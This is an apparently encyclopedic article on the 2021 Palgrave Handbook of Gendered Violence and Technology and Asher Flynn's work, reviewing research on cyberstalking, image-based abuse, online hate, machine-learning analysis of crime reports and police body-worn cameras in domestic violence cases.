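# The Palgrave Handbook of Gendered Violence and Technology (2021) and Asher Flynn's part in it

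## The handbook, its editors and its view of technology and violence

*The Palgrave Handbook of Gendered Violence and Technology* (2021) is an academic collection about abuse committed with digital technology and how police, courts, schools, campaigners and victims respond to it. It has 34 chapters and 722 pages. Palgrave Macmillan published the hardback on 29 November 2021 and the electronic edition on 1 January 2022, so some university records date its chapters to 2022. Most of it is behind a paywall, and a single chapter costs about $30.

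Three criminologists edited the book. In 2021 Anastasia Powell was an associate professor at RMIT University in Melbourne and a director of Our Watch, Australia's national organisation for preventing violence against women and their children. Asher Flynn was an associate professor at Monash University, also in Melbourne, and vice president of the Australian and New Zealand Society of Criminology. Lisa Sugiura was a senior lecturer in criminology and cybercrime at the University of Portsmouth in England. In later parts of the book, Powell also wrote about abuse by dating and other intimate partners, Sugiura about incels (men in online communities who call themselves involuntarily celibate), and Flynn, with co-authors, about police cameras and about deepfakes.

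Powell and the other editors open the handbook with a joint chapter, *Gender, Violence and Technology: At a Conceptual and Empirical Crossroad*, and arrange the remaining 33 chapters in blocks, from framing to responses.

| Block | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 2–8 | Victims' own accounts (2–4); gender, culture and politics (5–8) |
| Nature and impacts | 9–20 | Stalking and partner abuse (9–12); sexual and image-based abuse (13–16); online hate (17–20) |
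| Formal justice | 21–29 | Technologies for justice, such as police cameras and video evidence (21–24); law and its reform (25–29) |
| Community and activist responses | 30–34 | Online hate in Canada, school policy, corporate responsibility, activism in New Zealand, public reactions to online resistance |

### The terms

Flynn was already familiar with much of the handbook's vocabulary. In *Technology-Facilitated Domestic and Sexual Violence*, Henry, Flynn and Powell (2020) reviewed the research on digital abuse of adult women. They found many competing terms, with prefixes such as "cyber", "digital" and "online", and definitions so different that prevalence figures were hard to compare. For example, one team used "online victimization" to mean pressure for unwanted sexual cooperation or the spread of a victim's sexual content, while another included harassment and the receipt of explicit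 images in "cybervictimization".

Technology-facilitated abuse is harassment, control, threats or sexual harm carried out with digital devices or services. It can happen offline, for example through a recording device hidden in a woman's home. Gendered violence is violence in which gender shapes the causes, targets or effects. It includes violence against gender and sexuality diverse people.

Image-based sexual abuse means making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of a person, including altered images, without their consent. One example is a man posting nude photographs of a former partner on an "ex-girlfriend" website, beside her personal details. A sexualised deepfake is a realistic sexual image or video of a real person made or altered with AI, and deepfake abuse is making or using one without consent. The abstract of the handbook's deepfake chapter, by Flynn, Clough and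 Cooke (2021), opens with a case from late 2017, when a Reddit user uploaded videos that put female celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornography actors.

Cyberstalking is repeated unwanted pursuit or monitoring of a person by digital means, such as breaking into a former partner's email account and repeatedly sending messages about what is in it. In technology-facilitated sexual assault, an offender uses a device to help bring about a physical attack. Henry and colleagues give the example of "rape by proxy", in which an offender poses as the victim online and invites strangers to assault her. Online hate is abuse that expresses prejudice against a group, such as transphobic comments under a YouTube video.

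Domestic and family violence is the Australian term for abuse by a current or former partner or a relative. Its digital forms include controlling a partner's phone and internet accounts. Police officers wear body-worn cameras on their clothing to record encounters. Misidentification occurs when police mistakenly record the victim of domestic violence as the main aggressor.

The handbook calls a person who has been through any of this a "victim-survivor". Henry and colleagues preferred that word too, though they wrote "victim" for brevity. They also used "violence" and "abuse" interchangeably, because people whose partners never hit them may feel that their experience does not count as violence. This may be part of why so few report it or look for help.

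### The argument

In the mid-1990s some feminist writers expected the internet to loosen gender hierarchies. Sadie Plant wrote in 1995 that the spread of software sustained women's liberation. Carol Adams was much less hopeful a year later, arguing that gendered people had built cyberspace and would use it in ways that kept women subordinate. Henry and colleagues wanted to give weight to both Plant's view that technology shapes society and Adams's view that society shapes technology. Their review is the fullest open statement of the thinking that Flynn and Powell brought to editing the handbook, and most of the reasoning below comes from it rather than from the editors' opening chapter. The list of causes comes from Palgrave's description of the book.

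Henry and colleagues start from the claim that abuse through technology belongs with other gendered violence. Abusive men frightened and controlled their partners before they had phones to do it with, so on this view researchers should study abuse with and without technology together. The argument draws on Liz Kelly, who in 1988 described sexual violence as a continuum, a range of connected experiences rather than separate categories, and on Karen Boyle, who proposed in 2019 that researchers use several such continuums at once.

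The best support they cite is a set of Australian interviews by Heather Douglas, Bridget Harris and Molly Dragiewicz about how the legal system had responded to domestic violence. The interviewers did not ask specifically about technology, but 85% of the 65 participants mentioned it in the first of three interviews. These unprompted mentions are good evidence that phones and accounts are an ordinary part of abusive relationships, at least among people who have dealt with the legal system. They are weaker evidence about rape threats from strangers, which happen outside any relationship.

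Fiona Vera-Gray objected in 2017 that the term "technology-facilitated" makes the technology look like the problem and draws attention away from gender inequality. Henry and colleagues kept the term because they thought it conveyed technology's role, which is sometimes integral to the offence, while leaving researchers free to look for the causes elsewhere. That is a fair defence of using the term among specialists, but it does less to answer Vera-Gray's worry about how other people will understand it.

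Some surveys find that men experience digital abuse as often as women do, which makes it harder to justify calling the abuse gendered. Henry and colleagues answer that a count of incidents leaves out the relationship between the people, whether the abuse was repeated, what other abuse went with it and how frightened the victim was. In *Technology-Facilitated Abuse Victimization*, Powell and Flynn later found no gender difference in overall lifetime experience of such abuse among 4,562 Australian adults, but women more often reported sexual coercion, partner abuse and several forms of abuse from the same person.

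If digital abuse belongs with other gendered violence, it should have much the same causes. Palgrave's description of the handbook lists misogyny, racism, colonialism and homophobia as intersecting "drivers". The handbook takes an intersectional approach to them, analysing how gender combines with race, sexuality, colonialism or other inequalities to shape harm. For instance, an Indigenous woman on a dating app may receive a message that is both racist and misogynistic, and a study that counted only one of these would misdescribe her experience.

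Palgrave also calls the book "unique" in recognising these drivers together, which is too strong. Less than six months earlier, Flynn had published another large collection with Jane Bailey and Nicola Henry, *The Emerald International Handbook of Technology-Facilitated Violence and Abuse*. In its opening chapter, *Technology-Facilitated Violence and Abuse*, Bailey, Henry and Flynn (2021) named the same four drivers and added transphobia and ableism. They also wrote that the way companies structure and monitor their platforms for profit shapes the abuse and helps it spread.

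Calling prejudice a "driver" of abuse is a causal claim, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Surveys repeatedly show higher rates of abuse among groups that already face prejudice. Prejudice could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between the groups, such as age or time spent on dating apps. The content of the abuse provides some more direct evidence. Transgender adults, for example, report more harassment that is explicitly about their gender or sexuality.

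Henry and colleagues argue that technology helps shape violence and is not just another weapon. They draw on actor–network theory, an approach in sociology that Bruno Latour helped to found, which holds that objects as well as people affect how events turn out. Their example is an intimate image that someone posts without consent. People "like" and "share" it, and software registers those choices and recommends the image to more people, who make choices of their own. People and software together may spread the image to a hundred thousand viewers, though no one person decided that it should reach so many. A theory that looks only at the man who posted it will miss most of how the harm grew.

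Technology can also prolong the harm. Online material stays available and searchable, so a victim may suffer again years later when an employer or new partner searches her name, even though the perpetrator has done nothing further. Some abuse also had no close counterpart before the technology existed. Before the handbook was published, Henry and colleagues had already listed GPS tracking, drones and AI-made pornographic video among the newer means of abuse.

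If the causes are social and the technology multiplies the effects, then fixing devices and platforms will help only up to a point. A trial that Facebook began in November 2017 with Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, is a useful test of this. A person who feared that someone would share an intimate image of her contacted a partner agency, filled in a form and uploaded the image through a secure, single-use link. A Facebook analyst viewed the image and created a "hash", a string of data that identifies the file, and Facebook then deleted the image. If anyone later tried to post it, the system recognised the hash and blocked the upload.

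The design is clever and could matter a great deal to someone facing a specific threat. But it covered only Facebook and its subsidiaries, so the same image could be posted on any other site. It also required victims to know that the image existed, and many do not.

Henry and colleagues don't expect the law to fill the gap by itself either. They report five obstacles to police action: inconsistent laws, scarce resources, problems with evidence, offenders in other jurisdictions, and officers who blame victims or play down the harm. Civil claims cost more than many victims can pay. Henry and colleagues therefore also want support services, training, school and workplace programmes, and public campaigns against the attitudes that excuse abuse. This is the least tested part of their argument. They make a reasonable case that such attitudes are widespread, but they offer no trial results showing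 that such campaigns reduce digital abuse.

Flynn's position has changed little since. In Monash University's *A decade of digital harm* (2026), which announced her inaugural lecture as a full professor, she again said that responses "must look beyond individual tech platforms", to cultural attitudes and regulation. She now also calls for tighter rules on new AI tools, together with digital safety measures in workplaces and schools.

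### How the opening chapters carry the argument

Powell, Flynn and Sugiura follow their introduction with chapters by people who have lived through digital abuse, which suggests that they do not see it mainly as a technical problem. Morgan Barbour writes about resisting online sexual harassment, Naomi Sayers about the law from her experience as an Indigenous woman in the sex trade, and Noelle Martin about fighting back against technology-facilitated abuse. This order gives victim-survivors standing as authors before any researcher has classified what happened to them. Sayers's chapter also brings race and the criminal law into the book from the start.

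The next part, *Framing Gender, Technology & Violence*, takes a broader view. In *From individual perpetrators to global mobilisation strategies*, Giugni (2022) discusses organised digital violence against women. Giugni, who co-founded the think tank GenPol, had already opened Cambridge Judge Business School's *Five things you should know about digital gender-based violence* (2019) with the point that digital violence is gendered. Carolina Leyton Zamora and colleagues write about women from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, and Lauren Rosewarne treats digital abuse as a cultural and political problem.

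Neema Iyer's chapter, *Alternate Realities, Alternate Internets* (2021), shows most clearly how widely the framing can apply. Pollicy, a civic technology organisation that Iyer founded, led the research. Global Voices' *Toward a cyberfeminist future* (2020) reported that the study drew on interviews with more than 3,000 women aged 18 to 65 in Ethiopia, Kenya, Uganda, Senegal and South Africa, about digital safety and how the law, police and platforms respond to online violence. According to its abstract, the chapter treats that violence as a continuum, much as Henry and colleagues do, and finds that repeated bad encounters change how women use the internet.

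Iyer proposes a more radical remedy than Henry and colleagues, who want better reporting tools, services and education around the existing platforms. She calls for alternative digital networks that draw on feminist and decolonial practice and on Afrofuturism, a movement that imagines futures from African and diaspora perspectives. Her chapter also helps address a weakness that Bailey and colleagues admit in the field, which is that most published research comes from wealthy countries such as Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom.

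### The Emerald handbook and the book's reception

The two 2021 handbooks that Flynn edited overlap a good deal, but the Emerald volume has a broader subject. The umbrella term in its title, "technology-facilitated violence and abuse", includes child sexual exploitation and cyberbullying as well as violence against women, while the Palgrave book focuses on gender. The Emerald volume appeared on 4 June and lists 47 chapters, a count that seems to include short introductions to its sections. Its contributors come from 13 countries and seven sectors, including legal practice, regulation and the technology industry.

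The Emerald volume is also ordered differently. Bailey and colleagues begin with a spectrum of behaviours, cover harm through text and then images, turn to dating apps and intimate partners, and finish with legal and non-legal responses. The book has no opening part for first-person accounts, although many of its studies are based on interviews with victims. The two books are similar in substance. Bailey and colleagues ask readers to rethink what counts as "violence", to look at companies and states as well as bad individuals, and to go beyond criminal law.

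They also give a reason for that last point that the 2020 review does not develop, which is that some of the people digital abuse harms most have grounds to distrust the state. In one Emerald chapter, Bailey and Sara Shayan describe technology-facilitated acts against Indigenous people in Canada by the state as well as by individuals, and argue that mistrust of state responses is justified. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the answer is simply more policing. Another difference is that Emerald published the opening chapter under a Creative Commons licence, so anyone, including readers outside universities, can read it free.

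There is little evidence of how other scholars received the handbook. Under the heading "Reviews", Palgrave's sales page prints endorsements from two professors rather than independent reviews. Neil Chakraborti of the University of Leicester calls the book "essential reading", and Sandra Walklate of the University of Liverpool calls it "a landmark collection". Walklate also held a chair in criminology at Monash, Flynn's university. No journal appears to have reviewed the book. Citations are another rough measure, but only one early chapter, Giugni's, has a public count. The University of Bristol's research portal shows only four citations for it in the Scopus database.

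## What the chapters report on stalking, image-based abuse and online hate

Most of the handbook's evidence on the abuse itself is in chapters 9 to 20. Chapter 24 is among the chapters on justice but belongs with these, because its authors searched several years of crime reports for cases of abuse.

### Stalking and partner abuse

Researchers disagree about whether cyberstalking is a new kind of behaviour or ordinary stalking with newer tools. In *Cyberstalking*, Harewell, Pina and Storey (2021) set out both views and, according to their abstract, discuss why prevalence is hard to establish. In *Cyberstalking Perpetrators and Their Methods*, Weekes, Storey and Pina (2025) reviewed 80 articles from 2009 to 2024 and reported that the field still had no consensus.

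Most of the evidence they cite suggests that online and offline stalking are the same behaviour. Cavezza and McEwan compared online and offline stalkers in a forensic sample and found no significant difference in their motives or their demographic and clinical characteristics. Sheridan and Grant found no significant difference in the effects on victims. However, former partners made up 75% of the cyberstalkers in Cavezza and McEwan's sample, compared with 47% of the offline stalkers.

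The dispute is partly about what "cyberstalking" means. Weekes and colleagues use the word for stalking that happens solely online, while noting that most stalking cases mix online and offline behaviour. By that definition, a man who repeatedly messages his former partner and also waits outside her office is not a cyberstalker, which seems odd. Treating cyberstalking and offline stalking as one would also be practical, since police could then use the risk assessments they already have for stalkers. Researchers still need to test whether those assessments work for online cases.

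Harewell and her co-authors sort the existing typologies of cyberstalking into three kinds, based on technology, behaviour or motive. A technology-based typology groups cases by the tool, such as spyware or a GPS tracker. In the later review, March and colleagues offer an example based on behaviour, in which "passive" stalkers check when someone was last online, "invasive" ones read the person's messages, and "duplicitous" ones use fake accounts. Such schemes can classify the same act differently. March's team classes tracking a victim's location as "duplicitous", another team classes it as "surveillance", and a third puts it under "unwanted emails and spying".

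The motive-based kind looks more useful to police, because a rejected husband and a predatory stranger might send identical messages but pose different dangers. Cavezza and McEwan used a five-part scheme that Mullen and colleagues had devised for offline stalkers. They classed 75% of the cyberstalkers they studied as "rejected", meaning that they wanted reconciliation or revenge after a relationship ended, 14% as "resentful", and only 3% as "predatory", meaning that they were preparing an attack.

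These proportions depend heavily on whom researchers survey. When Reyns and colleagues surveyed college students, only 17% of cases involved a current or former partner, and 44% involved a stranger.

Victims commonly suffer anxiety, depression and poor sleep, and some change jobs or leave social media. The worst-affected victims may also be the hardest to find. Logan found that people whose stalkers had monitored them, for example by GPS or getting into their accounts, described more fear and disruption than people who had only received unwanted messages. Two other studies in the same review found that victims are less likely to report methods that involve no direct contact.

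Monitoring is especially easy for a partner, who may know the victim's passcodes or have set up her phone. Powell's chapter on partner abuse in *The Palgrave Handbook of Gendered Violence and Technology* is titled "Intimate Intrusions". In *Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Janickyj and Tanczer analysed more recent data from 1,525 referrals to Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity. Monitoring or control accounted for 49% of the abuse, harassment for 31%, economic abuse for 10% and image-based abuse for 6%. In the wider cyberstalking literature, unwanted contact is the most common method, most likely because those studies also include strangers and acquaintances, while Refuge deals with domestic abuse.

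### Image-based sexual abuse

*The Impact of Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence* (Worsley and Carter, 2022) reviewed 18 qualitative studies of people who had experienced this violence, which includes image-based abuse. Its abstract lists psychological, social, interpersonal and economic effects, and limited support from professionals and from friends or family. Reviews of qualitative studies can show how many parts of a person's life the abuse can affect, but not how common each effect is or whether women suffer more than men.

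Claire Meehan's chapter on young New Zealanders deals more directly with gender. She interviewed 106 school-aged young people in small friendship groups, along with six teachers. Her abstract describes informal rules about privacy that put girls at a disadvantage at every stage. Sex education taught girls that the best protection was not to send images. If a boy shared a girl's picture, classmates could blame her for ignoring that advice, and schools did little to challenge the blame.

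A British study found much the same. For *Understanding and Combatting Youth Experiences of Image-Based Sexual Harassment and Abuse*, published by ASCL, an association of school leaders, researchers held focus groups with 144 people aged 12 to 18 in seven schools. Boys gained status among their friends by sharing girls' images, while girls were shamed and blamed when someone shared theirs. Girls also felt more pressure than boys when asked for nudes.

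The pattern is more believable because two teams in different countries heard such similar accounts. But both teams spoke to young people in groups, where a boy may describe the rules his friends expect him to follow more readily than what he has done himself. This hardly matters for studying the rules, but it would matter a lot for estimating how many boys share images.

Meechan-Rogers, Jones and Ward (2021), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, examine the experiences of LGBTQ+ people. This group is worth looking at separately because a threat to share an intimate image can also be a threat to reveal someone's sexuality to their family or employer. In their acknowledgements, Meechan-Rogers and colleagues thank Flynn, Powell and five other researchers for letting them use an existing framework, so the chapter is not a fully independent check on the editors' ideas.

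### Online hate

Online hate is harder to study by asking victims, because a misogynistic forum post may not name anyone. Researchers can instead study the people who write such posts. Sugiura's chapter is about how incels justify their misogyny, and its title quotes one of them complaining that women "get away with the consequences of their actions". By claiming that other people let women off lightly, he can see himself as the injured party.

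One neighbouring chapter, by Pratiksha Menon and Julia DeCook, is about misogyny on the political left, among "Bernie Bros", a nickname for some male supporters of the American senator Bernie Sanders. Another, by Jo Smith, is about bystanders who come across hateful posts aimed at other people.

Andrew Farrell writes about violence through technology against Indigenous LGBTIQ+ people. His title, "It's Just a Preference", is a phrase dating-app users often use to defend profiles that exclude people by race. This is a difficult case for the idea that digital abuse lies on a continuum. One man's choice of whom to date is his own business, and few people would call it violence. But an Indigenous gay man who opens an app every evening and finds dozens of profiles rejecting people like him is in a different position, even though no single user has harassed him. He might well answer "no" to a survey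 question about whether anyone had abused him online.

### Finding abuse in crime reports

In *Using Machine Learning Methods to Study Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Soldner, Tanczer and colleagues (2021) tried to address the shortage of figures on abuse by partners by using reports that the public made to Crimestoppers, an independent British charity, between 2014 and 2019. The reports are unstructured text, so the team could not simply count the cases of tech abuse.

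They drew up more than 90 keywords in three groups. The first covers devices, such as "alexa", "tracker" and "lock". The second covers platforms and apps, such as "tinder" and "spyware", with variant spellings like "snap chat". The third, loosely called verbs, includes "stalking", "blackmailing" and "gaslight". Some terms, such as "light", "use" and "report", are extremely broad and must appear in plenty of messages about burglary or drugs, so keywords alone could not separate the relevant cases from the rest.

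For that the team trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new text into categories. Software first has to turn each report into numbers. The researchers tried using the proportions of short word sequences and of different parts of speech, but the classifier did worse with them. The settings they list suggest a linear model with an L1 penalty. This kind of model gives each feature of the text a weight, adds up the weights for a report and flags the report if the total is high enough. The penalty pushes many of the weights to zero, which makes it easier to see which features affect the decisions.

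According to the abstract, the paper offers insights into the types of tech abuse in the data, but the abstract gives no number of cases and no error rate. Anyone reusing the model would need the error rate most. For example, if 1,000 out of 100,000 reports involve tech abuse, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others will produce 900 correct flags and 1,980 false ones. Its recall, the share of true cases it finds, is 90%, but its precision, the share of flags that are right, is only 31%. A researcher who counted every flag as a case would report nearly three times as much abuse as there was.

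Soldner and colleagues released both the code and the trained model, so other teams can measure its errors on their own data. *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse* (2025) later applied similar methods to about 19,000 British police records of domestic abuse. It tested how well two models could identify the relationship between victim and offender, and reported precision and recall. The models were a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and DistilBERT, a compact language model. Identifying the relationship is a more modest aim than detecting abuse, but it is practical because police often record such details badly or not at all.

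Soldner's team could not have worked out how common tech abuse is from reports, even with a perfect classifier. Prevalence is the number of people abused divided by the population, and reports supply neither figure. Several people may report the same case, and many more victims never contact anyone. Some don't know there is anything to report, because the spyware is hidden or the behaviour seems normal to them. In one study of people whose experiences on Snapchat met the researchers' definition of cyberstalking, half did not think of it as cyberstalking.

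Trends in such data are just as hard to interpret. The Mayor of London's *Tech-enabled violence against women and girls is a global emergency* (2026) reports a 207% rise in tech abuse referrals to Refuge between 2018 and 2024, and a further 62% rise by 2025. Abuse may well have grown, but the figures could also reflect better publicity, or support workers who had learned to ask about phones. A large sample doesn't solve the problem, since Storey and Pina's 4,501 cases from another British charity, The Cyber Helpline, were also cases that somebody had decided to report. These collections can show what kinds of help people ask for, which can help a charity decide whom to train and in what.

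### Men and women in the surveys

A survey of the general population can reach victims who told nobody. For *Technology-Facilitated Abuse in Intimate Partner Violence (IPV)*, Gann and Cohen (2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample in the United States about cyberstalking, image-based sexual abuse and doxing (publishing someone's private details).

But definitions still vary between surveys. Weekes and colleagues found estimates of cyberstalking victimisation ranging from 3.4% to 40.8% in general and student samples. They cite Wilson and colleagues' review of 33 studies, which helps explain the range. About a fifth of those studies counted a single incident as cyberstalking, another fifth required at least two, and one required ten. Only 30% assessed whether the victim had feared for their safety. *What is tech abuse and how can we tackle it?* (Janickyj, Koukopoulos and colleagues,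 2025) reports the same problem for tech abuse in general.

Netsafe, New Zealand's online safety organisation, surveyed 1,001 people in 2019 about image-based sexual abuse. According to the summary in the Classification Office's *Online abuse and harassment of women and girls*, 5% of adults had experienced it online, about 4% had received threats to share their images, and men and women were equally likely to be victims. The last result fits awkwardly with the handbook's focus on gendered violence.

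On its own, this is weak evidence that the rates for men and women are equal. Five per cent of 1,001 is about 50 people, and if the true rates were 4% for men and 6% for women, a survey of this size would probably miss the difference. But Powell and Flynn's much larger Australian survey also found no overall gender gap, and it was large enough to detect a gap of more than a few points.

The total may not show a difference among young people. In the Netsafe survey, the abuse was more common among people under 30, particularly women aged 18 to 29. However, samples at these ages can be small. Flynn, Powell, Henry and their co-authors had 293 Australians aged 16 to 20 in a sample of 4,053.

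The reply that incident counts miss what is gendered about the abuse can be checked against evidence on its perpetrators, severity and effects. The evidence on perpetrators supports that reply least. Of the cyberstalking studies that Weekes and colleagues compared, five found women more likely to do it, at least to partners, three found more male perpetrators and one found no difference. Some of this research relies on people admitting to their own behaviour, and men and women may not be equally frank. Even so, these results do not show that cyberstalking is something men do to women.

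Differences in severity are a better argument. Dardis and Gidycz found that women more often engaged in "minor" pursuit, such as excessive contact, and men in "severe" pursuit, such as explicit threats or GPS tracking. Their categories don't measure severity alone, because they define minor pursuit partly by a wish to reconcile and severe pursuit partly by a wish to control. But two other studies found that male perpetrators used a greater number of behaviours than female perpetrators, including threats of violence and unwanted sexual advances.

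Domestic abuse as a whole also affects more women than men, though many men experience it too. *The technification of domestic abuse* (Sugiura, Button and colleagues, 2024) cites official figures of 1.7 million women and 699,000 men, or roughly five women for every two men. These figures cover all domestic abuse, whether or not it involves technology.

The school studies in New Zealand and Britain offer the clearest support on effects, since the same act earned boys status and brought girls shame. Because they are interview studies, they can't show how large the difference is. A survey could, by asking men and women who had been through the same thing how frightened they were and what they lost because of it. If their answers were similar, the reply would be much less convincing.

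For now, the word "gendered" fits severe partner abuse and the treatment of schoolgirls whose pictures get out much better than it fits everyday snooping. In a sample of 303 university students, more women (70%) than men (56%) thought it acceptable to read a partner's private conversations.

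## Police body-worn cameras and other technologies used for justice

Chapters 21 to 24 of *The Palgrave Handbook of Gendered Violence and Technology* cover technology that people use to respond to abuse. Flynn wrote the first, on police body-worn cameras, with Mary Iliadis, Zarina Vakhitova, Bridget Harris and Danielle Tyson. The same team later asked support workers and victim-survivors about the cameras. The other three are the Crimestoppers study, a chapter on video evidence in sexual assault trials and a chapter on anti-rape devices.

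### From the call-out to the courtroom

Police in Queensland and New South Wales began using body-worn cameras in 2015, and every Australian force now has them. Domestic and family violence takes up an estimated 40 to 60% of frontline police work in Australia, so better evidence from these call-outs could matter a great deal. Iliadis, Harris and colleagues (2024) report in *Police body-worn camera technologies in responses to domestic and family violence* that politicians, police and judicial officers have called the cameras a "game changer". Supporters say the cameras help at each step from the call-out to the trial.

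Recording starts when an officer turns on the camera, usually on arrival. The hope is that people will behave better when they know they are being filmed. The camera may also catch what officers miss. One woman told the researchers that her former partner had threatened her in Polish in front of the police, because he assumed they would not understand. The camera recorded him, and a translation later served as evidence.

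Of 37 victim-survivors who had encountered a camera, only three said that police had asked their permission to film. Fifteen said that police had told them about the recording but had not asked permission, nine said only that police had not asked, and ten did not know or could not remember.

A body-worn camera records the room, any visible injuries and what each person says before anyone has had much time to change their story, which could help police work out who the aggressor is. In some states, an officer can also film the victim's statement for use as her evidence-in-chief, the main account a witness gives for the side that calls her. She may then not have to tell the whole story again in court, though the defence can still cross-examine her. Police also hope to save time on written statements.

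Prosecutors hope that stronger evidence will produce more guilty pleas. The best evidence Iliadis and colleagues cite on whether it does is from Miami Beach, Florida, where Peterson and colleagues followed criminal charges after a six-month randomised trial of cameras. They found that footage had significant value as evidence, but that this varied by type of crime. It seemed most useful for offences against police officers, and potentially useful for domestic violence.

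The cameras also record the police. One woman in the Australian research used footage to support a misconduct complaint. Another, who could remember little of the incident, watched the recording in court and said it "cemented" her decision to leave her partner.

### What police thought of the cameras

In the handbook chapter *Police Body-Worn Cameras in Response to Domestic and Family Violence*, Iliadis, Vakhitova and colleagues (2022) analysed 452 responses to an anonymous online survey of police in Queensland and Western Australia, which they ran in 2019 and 2020. The chapter's abstract appears in *Police body-worn camera technology in response to domestic and family violence*, a project record from Australia's National Research Organisation for Women's Safety (ANROWS). According to the abstract, specialist and general officers often used cameras at domestic violence incidents, and specialists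 were more optimistic about the benefits.

The survey can't show why the specialists are optimistic. They may know better than their colleagues what happens to footage after a call-out, and have seen it help. They may also be more committed to the idea that police can handle domestic violence well.

A survey of police opinion also cannot show whether cameras make victims safer. Much of the chapter concerns whether officers thought cameras would change public views of police transparency, accountability and fairness, so police were partly guessing what other people would think. To measure outcomes, researchers would have to compare similar call-outs with and without cameras, counting charges, convictions, further violence and mistakes about who the aggressor was. The chapter does show that cameras were already routine in two large forces before anyone had asked many Australian victims about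 them.

Some police officers also had reservations. In a companion article on the same two forces, Vakhitova and colleagues reported that officers thought footage could lead to misidentification. One officer wrote that it might give "a distorted representation of the person requiring assistance".

The team also interviewed 30 practitioners from support services and specialist women's and legal services. The practitioners warned that a recording of one incident might show a "hysterical or angry woman" who seemed to be the problem, without the history that explained her behaviour. Their perspective is a valuable second view because they see what happens to their clients after the police leave, but it can't replace hearing from victims directly.

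### What victim-survivors thought

Between June 2021 and February 2022, the researchers ran a national online survey of victim-survivors. It received 119 responses, 109 of them from women. Participants rated statements about cameras from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Will cameras improve the chances of prosecution? | 5.65 |
| Will they produce objective evidence for court? | 5.59 |
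| Will they help police identify the abuser? | 5.06 |
| Will they cause privacy concerns for victims? | 4.82 |
| Will they lead police to identify the victim as the abuser? | 4.60 |
| Will they lead to the removal of children? | 4.19 |

On average, then, participants thought cameras somewhat more likely to help police identify the abuser than to mislead them. *How police body-worn cameras can facilitate misidentification in domestic and family violence*, a shorter paper by Iliadis, Harris and colleagues from the same survey, reports a higher median, 5.29, for the fear of misidentification. The full report's lower figure looks more reliable, because its medians for three groups that make up almost the whole sample range only from 4.4 to 5.0.

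The 37 survey respondents who had encountered a camera were sharply divided over whether it had been beneficial. Their average score was 5.2, but the median was 6.9, so about half gave close to the highest possible score. The rest must have averaged only about 3.5, which is on the "disagree" side. The camera seems to have greatly helped some victims but been useless or worse for others.

Their written comments are consistent with this. Eighteen participants said cameras could make them feel safe, and 12 said footage could spare victims from repeating their story. But 20 raised concerns about privacy, and 11 said being filmed had made their distress worse. One explained that a victim might hold back part of her account because the perpetrator would later see the video in court. If so, filming a statement could produce weaker evidence than a private conversation.

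The sample has serious limits. Two women's organisations recruited the participants through their newsletters and social media, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation or how respondents differed from people who did not respond. More than half lived in Queensland. Fifty-eight of the 119 participants had not known that police used cameras at domestic violence incidents, so their answers about benefits and risks were predictions.

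The researchers then interviewed 14 women who had encountered a camera. (Monash University's *Police body-worn camera technology in response to domestic and family violence* gives the number as 15.) Many said cameras exposed or worsened problems with police practice, while others said the cameras gave them security and validation. Iliadis and colleagues suggest that victims may support cameras more in theory than after experiencing them.

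The survey gives little support for that. People who had encountered a camera scored 5.9 for general support, against 5.7 for those who had not. They were less confident that footage helped victims give evidence in court, at 5.0 against 6.3, but the second group had only 19 people and the difference was not statistically significant. The women interviewed may have been more critical because they had to volunteer by email, which probably attracted people with strong feelings about what had happened.

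### How footage can contribute to misidentification

Suppose a man strangles his partner in their kitchen, and she scratches his face as she gets free. She calls the police, who arrive 20 minutes later. By then he is sitting down and speaking quietly. She is crying and shouting, and she tells the story in the wrong order. An officer's camera starts recording at the front door.

The footage accurately shows an injured man and a furious woman. It doesn't show him strangling her earlier, which may have left no visible mark, or the months of threats before that. He points to his scratch and says she attacked him. An officer who doesn't ask how he got the scratch, or about the history of the relationship, may record her as the main aggressor and apply for a protection order against her.

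A supervisor or prosecutor who checks the decision will watch the same footage, which begins late. In court, the woman will have to explain how she behaved in the footage. If her testimony differs from what she said that night, the other side can use this to attack her credibility, and Iliadis and colleagues list a perjury conviction among the possible consequences. She could also face criminal charges or lose her children.

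The example is invented, but several participants described parts of it. One said police had recorded only her reaction because the assault was over before they arrived. Another had called the police herself but was too stressed to say she needed help or was afraid, and the footage counted against her. A third had been frightened while her husband stayed calm, and worried about how "untrained police" would interpret the scene.

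Responses to trauma other than shouting can also mislead. One person may shake, cry or become angry, while another may become numb and withdrawn. Earlier research found that police were more likely to believe women who showed what officers considered a proportionate amount of sadness. A victim can therefore seem too emotional or not emotional enough, both to the officers present and to everyone who later watches the footage.

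Police made this mistake long before they had cameras. An officer without a camera would have walked into the same kitchen and seen the same scratch. The recording can make the mistake harder to correct because it looks like independent confirmation of the officer's judgement, even though it omits most of what the officer missed.

Footage can also help to correct the mistake. One participant said that her former partner had strangled her and then told police that she had stabbed him with scissors. They charged her with assault. She believed that he had wounded himself, and the footage showed a constable "putting words into his mouth". She was able to raise this in court, where she would otherwise have had only her word against theirs.

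Iliadis and colleagues write that police are "frequently" misidentifying victims, but their survey can't establish how often this happens. Its evidence on misidentification is mainly 26 written comments, some about real events and others about what people feared might happen. The comments make the mechanism credible, but they don't show whether cameras cause more misidentification than they correct.

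The survey also provides very little evidence about the people who may be most at risk. Other Australian research has found that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander women are at higher risk of misidentification, but only three survey participants gave Indigenous Australian as their main ancestry, and two of the 14 interviewees were Aboriginal or Indigenous. An intersectional approach would need a study designed around these women.

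### Whether cameras can fix the response

Victoria's Royal Commission into Family Violence, a public inquiry that reported in 2016, recommended that police trial body-worn cameras. It hoped the cameras would spare victims some of the trauma of court, provide better evidence and, above all, reduce paperwork for frontline officers. It also foresaw that footage might be used against victims whom police had misidentified as perpetrators, and called a rigorous evaluation "imperative".

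The evaluation fell short of that. In *Body-worn cameras*, Pfitzner, Walklate and McCulloch (2023) write that it had too little time and too few cases in which police and courts had used the technology, and that it did not include victims' perspectives. It also covered only filmed evidence-in-chief, not the other ways police use footage. McCulloch had led the evaluation, so she was partly describing the limits of her own work.

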